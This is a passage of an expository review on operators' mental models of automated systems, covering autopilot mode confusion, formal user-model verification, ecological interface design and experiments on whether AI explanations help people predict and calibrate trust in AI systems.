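In *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* (1990), the psychologist Neville Moray described a simplified mental model mathematically as a homomorphism, a mapping that can combine several parts of the real system into one element of the model while preserving the relations between the parts. He used the relation "is caused by". For example, a boiler operator might think of two pumps and a valve as "the water supply" and still know, correctly, that losing the water supply makes the boiler overheat.

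Moray identified three sources of error. The causal links in the operator's mental model may differ from those in the plant. The plant may change so that the map no longer fits. Or the operator may have to use the map in reverse, from the single element back to the several parts it covers. An operator who knows only that the water supply has failed can predict the overheating, but does not know whether to repair a pump or open a valve to stop it.

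### A machine with five states

Asaf Degani of NASA's Ames Research Center and Michael Heymann of the Technion developed a way to check whether a particular simplification is safe. *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* represents the machine as a diagram of states, with arrows for the events that move it from one state to another, and the user model as a second, smaller diagram. Degani and Heymann then check whether an operator who reasons from the smaller diagram, and sees only what the display shows, can always perform a specified task.

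They illustrate this with a machine that has five states. It starts in state 1 and moves when the operator presses a button. Two conditions, C1 and C2, determine its route:

| C1 | C2 | Route |
|---|---|---|
| True | Makes no difference | 1 → 2 → 5 |
| False | Selects the direct route | 1 → 3 → 5 |
| False | Selects the longer route | 1 → 3 → 4 → 5 |

If the task is just to reach state 5 by any route, the operator needs a user model with only two states and the fact that pressing the button leads from state 1 to state 5.

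Now suppose that state 2 is dangerous. In Degani and Heymann's example, it deploys an aircraft's thrust reversers in flight. The operator must then reach state 5 through state 3, which happens only if C1 is false, so the user model has to include C1. It can still leave out C2, because C2 takes effect only after the machine has reached state 3, and visiting state 4 does no harm.

To predict what the button will do, an operator has to know what C1 controls and be able to see whether C1 is true. An operator who lacks either can only guess, so the display has to show the same conditions that the operator has learned.

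The machine is the same in both cases, and only the task differs. To make this point, *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) draws both user models from the same diagram. Whether a user model is adequate therefore depends on what task the operator has to perform.

### Merging states

Designers also need a way to find a small user model. Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* uses the example of a vehicle transmission with eight internal states. Three of these (L1, L2 and L3) belong to low gear, two to medium and three to high. The transmission moves automatically between the states within a gear, and the driver changes gear by pushing a lever up or down. The driver has to know which gear the transmission is in and which gear the next push will select.

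The driver can manage with a user model of four states instead of eight. Three states, one for each gear, are too few because pushing the lever up from L1 or L2 selects medium, while pushing it up from L3 selects high. A driver who knows only that the transmission is in low gear cannot predict which gear a push will select. Low gear therefore needs two states, one for L1 and L2 together and one for L3. Medium and high need only one each, because in each of them a push in a given direction always selects the same gear. The four-state model works only if the display shows which part of low gear the transmission is in. A light that only blinked at every automatic change would not be enough, since the change from L1 to L2 would look the same as the change from L2 to L3.

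The same reasoning works for other machines. A designer can merge two states if the task never requires the operator to tell them apart and no event leads from them to outcomes that the operator must tell apart. Degani and colleagues outline a procedure that starts with the coarsest grouping the task allows. The designer then splits any group from which the same event can have two importantly different results, and repeats this until no such group is left.

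A computer checks a user model by running it alongside the full machine through every possible sequence of events, looking for two kinds of failure. In an error state, the user model indicates one mode while the machine is in another. In a blocking state, the machine makes a change that appears on the display but has no counterpart in the user model. If neither can occur, the user model is correct for that task. The check doesn't test whether people will find the display legible or the model easy to remember, which Heymann and Degani leave to other methods.

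### The altitude an autopilot would not capture

Degani and Heymann applied this analysis to the autopilot of a modern airliner, using a flight simulator to establish the autopilot's actual behavior. In their example, an aircraft at 5,000 feet is climbing to 9,000 in vertical-speed mode. At 7,000 feet the autopilot switches by itself to capture mode and begins to level the aircraft off gradually. At 8,500 feet, a controller tells the crew to go back down, and the pilot turns a knob to select the new altitude.

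The pilot does the same thing in both cases, but the result depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the altitude at which the capture began. If the new altitude is 8,000 feet, which is above it, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If the new altitude is 6,000 feet, which is below it, the aircraft does not follow the instruction and keeps climbing, with no altitude at which it will stop.

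The pilots' training manual gave a simpler rule. According to Degani and colleagues, a reader would conclude that selecting any altitude the aircraft had already passed would cancel the capture:

| Altitude selected at 8,500 feet | Expected from the manual | What the autopilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 feet | Continues climbing | Descends and levels off at 8,000 |
| 6,000 feet | Continues climbing | Continues climbing |

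The manual's user model merges cases that pilots must separate to do the task. It divides altitudes into those above and below the aircraft, but the autopilot divides them at the altitude where the capture began.

An airline could teach pilots the correct rule, but they would also need to know where the capture began, and this varies. The formula that Degani and colleagues give amounts to starting the capture when the remaining height equals

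(climb rate)² / 2*a*

where *a* is the vertical acceleration that the autopilot uses to level off. If *a* is 1.6 feet per second squared, about a twentieth of gravity, an aircraft climbing at 2,500 feet a minute starts levelling off about 540 feet below its target. At half that climb rate, it starts only about 135 feet below. A pilot therefore cannot memorise one figure.

The mode label on the display changes to "capture", but the display does not record the altitude at which this happens. The pilot would have to notice the change, immediately read the moving altitude scale, and remember the number in case a controller called. If pilots were taught the rule but the display stayed the same, they would still lack the altitude they need to apply it. Degani and Heymann conclude that unless the designers change the autopilot itself, they have to change the display to show either that altitude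 or whether the aircraft will level off.

Degani and Heymann also cite a real incident in which a crew was climbing to 27,000 feet. The aircraft had reached 26,500, with the autopilot in capture mode, when a controller told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet.

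The incident shows that the behaviour can be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that the hidden condition caused the mistake. A pilot who remembered the manual's simpler rule would have expected the climb to continue, because 24,000 feet was well below the aircraft. The rule mispredicts the autopilot only for altitudes between the one where the capture began and the aircraft's current altitude. That range may be narrow, but a pilot cleared to an altitude within it has no way of knowing that it falls there.

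### Searching for mode confusion by computer

An autopilot has too many possible sequences of events for anyone to check by hand. Model checkers, programs that explore every state a finite design can reach, can check them automatically. Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, applied one to an automation surprise that several Airbus A320 crews had experienced.

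The surprise could occur when the crew had to descend steeply late in an approach. They would use vertical-speed mode and select the altitude for a possible go-around, which was above the aircraft. If they then extended the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed fell below the aircraft's speed. To protect the aircraft, the autopilot switched from vertical-speed mode to one of two "open" modes, depending on the selected altitude. Because that altitude was above the aircraft, it switched to open climb, and the aircraft started to climb while the crew were trying to descend to the runway.

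Crow and colleagues described this part of the autopilot with six variables and about ten rules. They needed to know only whether the aircraft was above or below its speed limit, not its exact speed. They specified that the autopilot should never enter open climb during a descent, and the program found the sequence that broke this requirement. It found no problem with an alternative design that stays in vertical-speed mode and reduces the rate of descent, which is how Airbus had solved the problem. They also gave the program a pilot's model of the autopilot that lacked the rarely encountered change to open climb, and it found the point at which the autopilot's behavior would differ from what the pilot expected.

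Crow and colleagues knew what requirement to write because the surprise was already well known. The designer of a new autopilot would have to think of the requirement without that help. The program can search every sequence of events, but only for violations of the requirements someone has given it.

Experts have a different weakness. In a study for Airbus, Javaux tried to find what Crow and colleagues call the minimal safe mental model, the simplest one with which a pilot can operate the autopilot safely. Seven instructors and test pilots considered the conditions for 268 possible mode changes on the A340, and rated from 1 to 4 how important it was for pilots to know about each condition. Engaging both autopilots together, for instance, involved nine conditions, five of which scored above the cut-off of 2.5. Pilots could supposedly forget the other four, including the limits on pitch and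 bank.

The experts agreed about some mode changes and differed widely about others. They judged by recalling accidents and incidents, so they could easily overlook a danger that none of them had encountered. Crow and colleagues proposed using the model checker to test the experts' reduced model against the autopilot's actual rules. This seems sensible, because experts can judge which outcomes matter and a computer can search for every way of reaching them.

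### Tasks nobody listed

The formal method starts from a list of tasks, and a user model that is correct for those tasks may fail when a new one comes up. The two-state model of the five-state machine works until someone discovers that state 2 is dangerous. An operator who doesn't know about C1 then cannot avoid state 2.

Equipment failures make the list difficult to complete. The phaser bank has four components that can fail: the booster, the phasers and the two accumulators. If each one either works or does not, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A machine with 20 such components has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Designers can write procedures for the likely failures and perhaps for the most dangerous of the others. In the remaining cases, an operator has to reason from how the parts connect. Kieras found this knowledge useful, but a user model designed for normal operation may omit it. Kieras and Bovair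 expected knowledge of the mechanism to help most with malfunctions, new goals and partly forgotten procedures.

The method also requires a machine that engineers can describe as a finite set of states, with a definite response to every event. Autopilots suit it well because, according to Degani and Heymann, logical statements make up more than 80 percent of the code in modern flight-control systems, and equations for continuous quantities make up the rest. Analysts can often reduce a continuous quantity to a few ranges, as Crow and colleagues did with speed, but a boundary in the wrong place can make the model wrong, as in the altitude-capture case. No one can write a usable state diagram for a large language model.

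Even a correct user model helps only if the operator remembers it when it matters. Javaux argued that pilots tend to forget conditions that are almost always true. A formally minimal model may well include some of these, because any condition that affects the outcome, however rarely, has to stay in the model.

### Ten pilots and three predicted conflicts

In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) used pilots to test predictions from a formal analysis. They designed an autopilot based on several real ones and represented it as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. One set of tokens tracked the autopilot's state, and another tracked what the pilot could be expected to believe about it. They looked for automatic changes that would move the autopilot's tokens but not the pilot's, found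 three such changes, and built a simulated flight around them.

Ten general aviation pilots began with a 20-minute tutorial on the autopilot's rules, including the unusual ones, and had to recall them correctly at least twice. During an hour's practice in the simulator, they faced all three critical situations, explained what the autopilot was doing and recovered from each one. They then repeated the rules once more and flew the 15-minute test.

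| What the autopilot did | Pilots who encountered it | Pilots who dealt with it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Climbed to avoid excessive speed after the pilot had told it to level off | 9 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, just below the target altitude | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off during a descent | 9 | 1 |

The first conflict put the aircraft at risk of colliding with traffic 600 feet above. All eight pilots who failed to deal with it said afterwards that they had not noticed the mode change or the extra height. They had been busy setting the controls to follow a series of instructions from air traffic control. Every pilot noticed the second conflict, probably because they were watching the altimeter as they approached their target, but half took 18 seconds or more to respond usefully, although pressing the autopilot button would have been enough. Almost all noticed the third conflict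 too, but only one said he understood it, and the others thought the autopilot had broken down.

The experiment supports the prediction that these changes would cause trouble. It does not show how well the analysis distinguishes dangerous changes from harmless ones, because the researchers built the test flight around changes they expected to be dangerous. They also acknowledge that their method may miss some conflicts, that light-aircraft pilots have less experience with automation than airline crews, and that everyone met the three conflicts in the same order.

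The results cast doubt on the view that a small, correct model is enough. Within the previous couple of hours, these pilots had learned the relevant rules and shown that they could use them. In the first conflict, the display even showed the aircraft's vertical speed in red. A formal check could count that as adequate information, but pilots who were looking elsewhere did not see it. For the third conflict, Pizziol and colleagues suggest a message explaining why the autopilot levelled off, so that a pilot would not have to work this out from two separate rules during a descent.

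## The view that opacity is the obstacle and can be reduced

The pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' work knew the autopilot's rules, but the display did little to help them connect those rules to what the aircraft was doing. Some researchers see this kind of opacity as the main problem. They argue that people can handle a very complex system if they can see the relations that govern it, but that designers too often hide those relations.

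The best-developed version of the argument comes from research on industrial control rooms. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, proposed a method called ecological interface design. The name comes from the psychologist James Gibson's work, which held that people perceive directly what their surroundings let them do. Someone looking for a seat sees that a rock is the right height without measuring it. Control rooms of the time showed operators separate measurements, with one indicator for each sensor, and operators had to work out what the numbers meant together.

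Vicente and Rasmussen ask the reader to imagine tying a pair of shoes by typing commands to robot arms that hold the laces. The person cannot see the shoe and has only meters, which give three coordinates for each of five objects: two laces, two arms and the shoe. An easy job becomes nearly impossible even though all fifteen meters are accurate, and if a lace snapped, no meter would show it directly.

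A system can be opaque in this sense even when no information is hidden. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) write in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that the old control-room displays typically contained all the necessary data, but their layout did not make clear the relations that mattered for control.

### A display for a water-heating plant

Vicente and Rasmussen tried the method on a simulated plant called DURESS. Two streams of water feed two tanks, and either stream can supply either tank. The operator has to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting a changing demand for water from each. The controls are six valves, two pumps and two heaters, all of which act with a delay.

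Two relations govern each tank. The first is that the volume changes at a rate of

(inflow − outflow) / density

and the second is that

temperature = energy / (volume × density × specific heat)

The second relation contains a trap. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres at exactly 40 °C, and the operator adds 25 litres at 10 °C to meet demand. The temperature falls to

(100 × 40 + 25 × 10) / 125 = 34 °C

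and the operator has to correct it again. Heating the water leaves its volume alone, so it is better to settle the volume first and then the temperature. In a 1986 experiment with a similar plant, which Vicente and Rasmussen cite, most people discovered this strategy only after 12 trials.

A conventional display for DURESS is a diagram of the pipework, with the valve and heater settings and the level and temperature of each tank. The ecological display adds the flow through each valve to this diagram. If a valve is set to open but its flow is zero, the operator can see at once that it is blocked.

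It also shows the two relations as shapes. For the water balance, a bar at the top shows the inflow, a bar at the bottom shows the outflow, and a line joins their ends. When the bottom bar is longer, the line leans outwards, which shows that the tank is emptying. A matching figure shows energy entering and leaving. A diagonal line between the two figures gets steeper as the volume rises. Another line runs horizontally from the energy level to the diagonal, then drops to the temperature scale, so the operator can see why the same energy gives a lower temperature in a fuller tank.

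The display helps the operator diagnose a fault by ruling out part of the plant at each step. If the temperature drifts and the diagonal has moved, the cause is in the water balance. If the diagonal has not moved, the cause is in the energy balance, and the operator can check whether the heater, the incoming water or the outflow has changed.

The approach also addresses a weakness of small user models, which may fail on a task nobody listed. Vicente and Rasmussen based their display on the conservation of mass and energy, which holds during any fault. If 10 litres a minute flow in and 6 flow out, the volume should rise by 4 litres a minute. If it rises by only 1 litre a minute, either 3 litres a minute are escaping or a sensor is wrong, and the operator can work this out without having practised for a leak.

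They thought that even with a display, operators would still need instruction, especially for faults they had never met. Operators would also have to trust the designer, who decides in advance which properties to show. A fault could make a property the display omits important, as the tension in a lace becomes important when the lace snaps.

### What operators gained

*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) reported the first experimental comparison of the two displays. People with theoretical training in heat and fluid flow, and novices without it, watched DURESS run normally, with a fault, or with its variables changing at random. They then diagnosed what had happened and recalled the state of the plant. Vicente concluded that the ecological display could better support problem solving because it more closely matched the trained group's mental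 model. This result is limited because a display that matches an expert's model does not necessarily give a novice that model. Later work with the same plant found some evidence that people needed theoretical knowledge to get the full benefit of the ecological display.

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month test of whether practice would close the gap between the displays, as it had between people who had and had not studied Kieras and Bovair's diagram. The test used a newer version of the plant. One group used the ecological display and the other a conventional piping diagram, and both started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. Individuals differed substantially, but overall the ecological group detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner.

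Accurate diagnosis is fairly good evidence of an accurate mental model, but people may also diagnose well because the display shows them what they would otherwise have to work out, and they could be unable to do so without it. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, a study of air traffic control, still treats the idea that ecological interfaces lead to a deeper understanding of the work as a hypothesis.

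In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the approach in a full simulator of a nuclear plant, a far more complicated system than two tanks of water. The six licensed crews worked in plants of the same type. They used three displays: a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with some added graphics, and an ecological one. Plant procedures covered the disturbances in only three of the six scenarios. An expert scored the turbine operators' actions before and after the first alarm against solutions agreed beforehand.

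Lau and colleagues expected the ecological display to do better in general, especially when no procedure covered the problem. It had a marked advantage only while operators were monitoring the plant for unanticipated events. It made no difference once they were responding to alarms, or when a procedure covered the problem. The study had only six crews, so it could easily have missed smaller benefits. The pattern still makes sense, because an operator following a written procedure has less need to reason from the balance of mass and energy.

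These results concern the plant more than its automation. In DURESS, the operator sets the valves, pumps and heaters, and the display shows the physics of the water. An autopilot's mode rules, however, are design choices that physics does not determine. Van Paassen and colleagues describe ecological displays for cockpits, including one that shows how steeply an aircraft can climb compared with the terrain ahead. This helps pilots understand what the aircraft can do, which is different from knowing when the autopilot will change mode. The approach has also proved harder to use outside process control, and *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* reports usability concerns and misconceptions in those other settings.

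### Systems with no equation to draw

The designer of a plant display can start from two equations. A system that learns from data gives its designer nothing so convenient, even when every number in it is public. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, illustrate the problem with a formula for the rent of a flat:

rent = 2.1 × area + 0.6 × bedrooms + 500

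Anyone can see that a bigger flat costs more. They then put two intermediate quantities between the flat and its rent, as a neural network would:

*z*₁ = 0.4 × area + 0.8 × bedrooms − 232

*z*₂ = 1.4 × area + 2.8 × bedrooms − 500

rent = 0.2 × *z*₁ − 0.4 × *z*₂ − 125

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

rent = 28.6 − 0.48 × area − 0.96 × bedrooms

In this version, rent falls as a flat gets bigger, and a large flat has a negative rent. Druce and colleagues presumably did not intend this, but it supports their point, because the absurd result is easy to miss even when all three lines can be read. A real network may have millions of intermediate quantities, and the non-linear steps between them prevent anyone from collapsing it into one line.

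Druce and colleagues worked on explainable AI for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their project and the other AI experiments described here date from 2024 or earlier and used systems that are now well out of date, so the experiments are useful mainly as evidence about how people respond to explanations.

The researchers began with an agent that had learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent appeared to dodge enemies at the last moment, and the researchers wanted software that could explain such a move, for example by showing that the agent would have gone straight on if no enemy had been there. They could not get a sensible explanation from the software, and eventually suspected that the problem lay in the agent. Its score plummeted when they removed the enemies, marked part of the board as already covered, or moved the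 player elsewhere. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for avoiding enemies.

An observer who thought the agent was dodging would have had a false mental model. No display could have replaced it with a short, true one, because a complete account would have been a list of situations and moves about as long as the behaviour itself. More varied training can make an agent more regular. In another game, Druce and colleagues found that after training on 10,000 variants, one type of agent coped with 90 percent of new variants, and the type they had used for Amidar coped with 80 percent.

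Explanations can also encourage observers to see rules that are not there. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affect an AI's output, and observers may read the highlighted areas as what the AI is "thinking about". Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used such maps for game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often unfalsifiable and could be highly subjective. They tested some explanations by changing the game and checking whether the agent responded as the explanation implied. They concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

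### Four targets and many pictures

Saliency maps might still help if people combined them with other information. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied AI. In an earlier online experiment, explanations had helped 120 people predict an agent's play in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. But a StarCraft II player has about 10²⁶ possible actions, so Anderson and colleagues built a much smaller game of the same kind. In it, an agent controlled a tank surrounded by four quadrants and chose 14 times which object to attack.

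The agent estimated the future score from each possible attack. It did this separately for six types of gain or loss, such as damaging an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and added the results:

*Q*(state, action) = *Q*₁(state, action) + … + *Q*₆(state, action)

The agent then chose the attack with the highest total. Suppose that attacking a large fort is worth +40 for damage, +100 for destruction and −35 for harm to friendly forts, and that attacking a small fort is worth +20, +100 and −5. The totals are 105 and 115, so the agent attacks the small fort. People can tell which attack it preferred from the totals alone, but they need to see the parts to learn that it avoided the large fort because of the harm to friendly forts.

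One group saw these parts as "reward bars", another saw saliency maps, another saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone predicted each attack before seeing it, and at the end described how the agent made its decisions. Anderson and colleagues scored the descriptions on four basic ideas worth 25 points each, such as that the agent tried to maximise its score.

Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points between the two averages, which is large, although individual scores varied widely. Part of the gain may have arisen because the reward bars, which display the expected score, came close to supplying one of the answers. Of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score, 36 had seen the bars.

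The prediction results were less encouraging. At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate of the four groups and the control group was the most accurate. At one of these, someone in the control group correctly predicted that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with both explanations considered the tank's own health, then which objects were friendly, then which enemies were strongest, and chose the wrong target. No group showed signs of predicting better as the session went on.

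The reward bars did help in a case that defied common sense. The agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city because destroying a fort earned more reward. Only 19 people predicted this the first time the agent faced such a choice, and 13 of them had been seeing reward bars.

The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. During training it had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and it still expected penalties for this after it had stopped. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen the bars. About half of the participants had seen the bars, so most of those who could have noticed the flaw missed it.

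People who saw the reward bars also rated the work as significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only the maps. For every possible attack, the software calculated 35 saliency images, five for each of the six reward types and five for the total, which is a lot for a decision among a few targets. The agent was a set of very small networks, each with a single layer of 64 units, so the explanation in this experiment may well have been harder to understand than the rule it was meant to convey.

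### Players who expected a different kind of AI

Druce and colleagues used a StarCraft II game in which two groups of five marines defended a base against waves of three enemies. The player could control both groups or hand one to an AI, and scored up to 200 points for surviving marines and up to 100 for the condition of a supply depot. The AI helped in some waves and did harm in others, so players had a reason to learn which were which.

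The first scenario required the AI to handle both small manoeuvres and overall strategy. Players without a background in AI had about an hour with the explanations, and Druce and colleagues concluded that no explanation could cover so many behaviours in that time. Opening every part of the agent to inspection would not have helped players with so little time.

For the final study, they used a small custom game and deliberately built failures into the AI. Under one rule, the AI stopped attacking and just walked towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Failures like this affected about a third of the waves. Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with it again after exploring explanations of its actions in recorded games. An explanation might be that the AI had attacked a certain place because of the number of enemies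 in the top half of the map and the health of the marines.

Druce and colleagues found that participants had better mental models and higher scores after the explanations, and found no significant improvement without them. People also became better at choosing when to use the AI. Some used their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quadrant so that the planted failure would not occur. To do this, a player has to know the condition that causes the failure, which is more than a general sense that the AI is unreliable.

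This test favoured explanation because the failures followed short rules that the researchers knew. The explanations also came last, so extra practice may have contributed to the improvement. People can sometimes learn an AI's errors from feedback alone, as the worker on the simulated production line does, but a rule that combines a location with an odd number would be hard to discover that way.

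The participants had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, and this experience misled them because commercial game companies tune their AI opponents to perform as players expect almost all the time. After a few conspicuous failures, several participants declared the AI "terrible" and were reluctant to use it at all. Others attributed feelings to it ("It is scared of the big enemies") or credited it with tactics when it was only attacking whatever was nearest.

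Some participants understood correct explanations but rejected them because they thought no human player would fail in that way. Missing information was no longer the obstacle for them. Druce and colleagues had to supplement the explanations with instruction. An experimenter guided participants through the interface, had them read explanations aloud and say what they meant, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. The improvement came from the explanations and instruction together, so it is difficult to know how much participants would have improved with the explanations alone.

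### Explanations that made a fault harder to see

In both game experiments, the explanations were based on calculations or tests of what the agent did. Many AI systems can instead explain their answers in ordinary language, which is much easier to read but may have little to do with how the system reached its answer. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether such explanations help people notice an obvious fault.

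Sieker and colleagues used systems that answer questions about pictures, and secretly removed the colour from some of the pictures before the systems processed them. They chose questions that each system answered correctly when the picture was in colour and incorrectly when it was in greyscale, so the missing colour very likely caused the error. The 160 participants always saw the pictures in colour. Half saw only the system's answers, and half also saw its explanations. Participants rated the system's ability to recognise colours, shapes and materials and to understand the scene, on a scale from 1 to 5.

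If the explanations had worked, people who read them should have rated colour recognition no higher than people who saw only the answers. They rated it higher, along with everything else. These are the average ratings for the greyscale pictures, with shapes, materials and scene combined into one figure:

| Pictures and system | Colour, answers only | Other abilities, answers only | Colour, with explanations | Other abilities, with explanations |
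|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated objects, NLX-GPT | 1.69 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.73 |
| Computer-generated objects, Uni-NLX | 1.84 | 2.19 | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Photographs, NLX-GPT | 1.73 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 2.44 |
| Photographs, PJ-X | 1.71 | 1.88 | 2.25 | 2.36 |

Sieker and colleagues call the result an illusion of competence. This seems right for the photographs, where explanations raised the rating for colour nearly to the level of the others. For the computer-generated objects, all the ratings rose, but the gap between colour and the other abilities widened, from 0.31 to 0.80 for NLX-GPT and from 0.35 to 0.50 for Uni-NLX. People may have identified the fault slightly better with these objects, while also thinking better of the system overall.

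The wording of the explanations suggests a reason. Given a greyscale photograph of a summer scene, one system answered that it was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It could not see the green and had presumably guessed it, since trees are usually green. A reader who can see the green trees takes the answer as evidence that the system sees colour. With the generated objects, a guess is more likely to be visibly wrong, as when a system mentioned a large yellow cylinder that was not in the picture.

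Participants could also check every answer against the picture. Ordinary users often lack this advantage, because people usually ask an AI a question when they don't know the answer. Today's systems write far more fluently than these did, so an explanation that doesn't reflect the system's reasoning is probably at least as persuasive now.

Sieker and colleagues summarise two studies from 2021 that support the same conclusion. Bansal and colleagues had people classify texts and answer questions with an AI's help, in some cases with the important words highlighted. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This finding concerns reliance rather than understanding. Kim and colleagues tested the error boundary more directly and found that visual explanations did not enable people to tell an image classifier's correct predictions from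 its incorrect ones.

### When disclosure lowers the load

The water-heating display lets the operator look at a leaning line instead of reading two flow rates and subtracting them. Anderson and colleagues' saliency maps gave people something extra to interpret, and they still had to work out what the agent would do. Disclosure is most likely to help when it replaces a calculation the user would otherwise have to make.

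An explanation also has to be shorter than the behaviour it accounts for. A planted rule with two conditions can explain failures across many waves of a game, but no short rule summarised the Amidar agent's memorised moves. Between these extremes, a designer can shorten an explanation only by leaving things out, and must then consider, like the designer of a user model, whether the omissions could matter for the task.

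An explanation that comes from a separate process, or that the system generates as more text, can be wrong independently of the answer. The user then has to learn when to believe the explanation as well as when to believe the answer, and this second error boundary may be harder to learn than the first. In the experiment with greyscale pictures, people would have had to learn that a system that mentions green trees may not be able to detect green.

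Time limits which displays and explanations people can use. Participants in the six-month study had time to practise reading the plant display until it took little effort. Anderson and colleagues allowed eight minutes for most decisions, and people given both explanations still felt rushed. Druce and colleagues considered their agents too complex to explain during play, so they offered explanations in a review afterwards. A pilot in a steep descent has even less time, so for such work this kind of explanation belongs in training, and the cockpit display has to be readable at a glance.

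Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, because at four of their 14 decisions at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly without any. This would spare people unnecessary reading, but they would have to recognise when they need help. The experienced pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested were often unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and someone who is confidently wrong about an autopilot has no reason to ask for an explanation.

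Druce and colleagues also suggest making the system itself easier to understand. A simpler, more consistent and less capable AI, they propose, may produce better results in a team with a person than a more capable one with complex behaviour. Their project aimed to explain capable systems without reducing their performance, so this is a considerable concession to the view that complexity is itself part of the problem.

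## Which patterns of AI error users can learn

Druce and colleagues suggested that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner. This is hard to test on working systems because they differ in many ways at once. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) instead used the simulated production line on which a worker takes advice from an AI inspector, so that they could change the pattern of the AI's mistakes and little else.

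### Learning when the inspector is wrong

The objects on the line vary in shape, colour and size. For each one, the worker can either accept the label that Marvin, the inspector, recommends or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right label but earns nothing. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if Marvin is wrong. The worker sees the result after every choice.

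If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns an average of

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents

which is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.8. A worker should therefore accept advice on any kind of object that Marvin gets right more than 80 percent of the time, and press the button for the rest. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper by the same team, Marvin starts out right exactly 80 percent of the time. Accepting everything then earns nothing on average, and neither does always pressing the button. The only way to make money is to find out which objects Marvin gets wrong.

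The researchers deliberately generated the correct labels at random so that nobody could learn to recognise a defect. Workers could therefore raise their scores only by learning about Marvin's errors.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk. On average, the workers came closer to the best possible earnings as the rounds went by. In one case, for example, the AI, Marvin, was wrong about small circles, and the worker first learned to overrule it on small red ones. The worker then took several losses on small blue circles before learning to overrule Marvin on those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the worker apparently concluded that colour made no difference, and made few mistakes after about round 45.

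### Short rules and extra features

The researchers first varied the number of clauses needed to state the error boundary. Some workers faced a rule with one clause, such as "red and square", and others faced a rule with two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Workers scored higher with one clause. The researchers gave different workers in the same condition equivalent rules with different features, such as "blue and circular" instead of "red and square", because a bright colour might be easier to notice than a shape.

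They also varied how many features of each object the workers could see. Scores generally fell as the number rose, even though the extra features had nothing to do with Marvin's mistakes. A count of the possible rules suggests why. Suppose each of *n* features has two values. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways to pick two features and four ways to pick their values, so the number of possible two-feature rules is

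4 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

| Visible features | Possible two-feature rules | Rules still possible after one error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 60 | 15 |
| 10 | 180 | 45 |

The last column assumes that Marvin errs only on objects that fit the rule. If Marvin makes a mistake on a small red circle, the rule could then be small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. If the object had ten features instead of three, there would be 45 possible rules, and few people could keep track of them all.

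The number of possible rules also helps explain why error patterns with two clauses are hard to learn. Three features allow up to 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs of two-feature rules, although some pairs reduce to something simpler. Adding a second clause therefore enlarges the search about as much as going from three features to six.

With the number of visible features held constant, workers scored higher when a single-clause rule named more of them, even though this made the rule longer. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. With three features there are eight kinds of object, and "small" covers four, "small and circular" two, and "small, red and circular" only one. Someone who learns bad cases one at a time, as the worker with the small circles did at first, therefore has the fewest to remember when the rule names all three features.

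### Errors that follow a rule only some of the time

So far, Marvin had been wrong about every object that fitted the rule and right about every other object. Bansal and colleagues then made the errors less consistent:

| Chance of error on objects that fit the rule | Chance of error on other objects | Average gain from accepting advice on other objects | What workers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved with practice |
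| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved with practice |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved, but found it harder to trust Marvin |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Barely improved, with about 50% choosing correctly |

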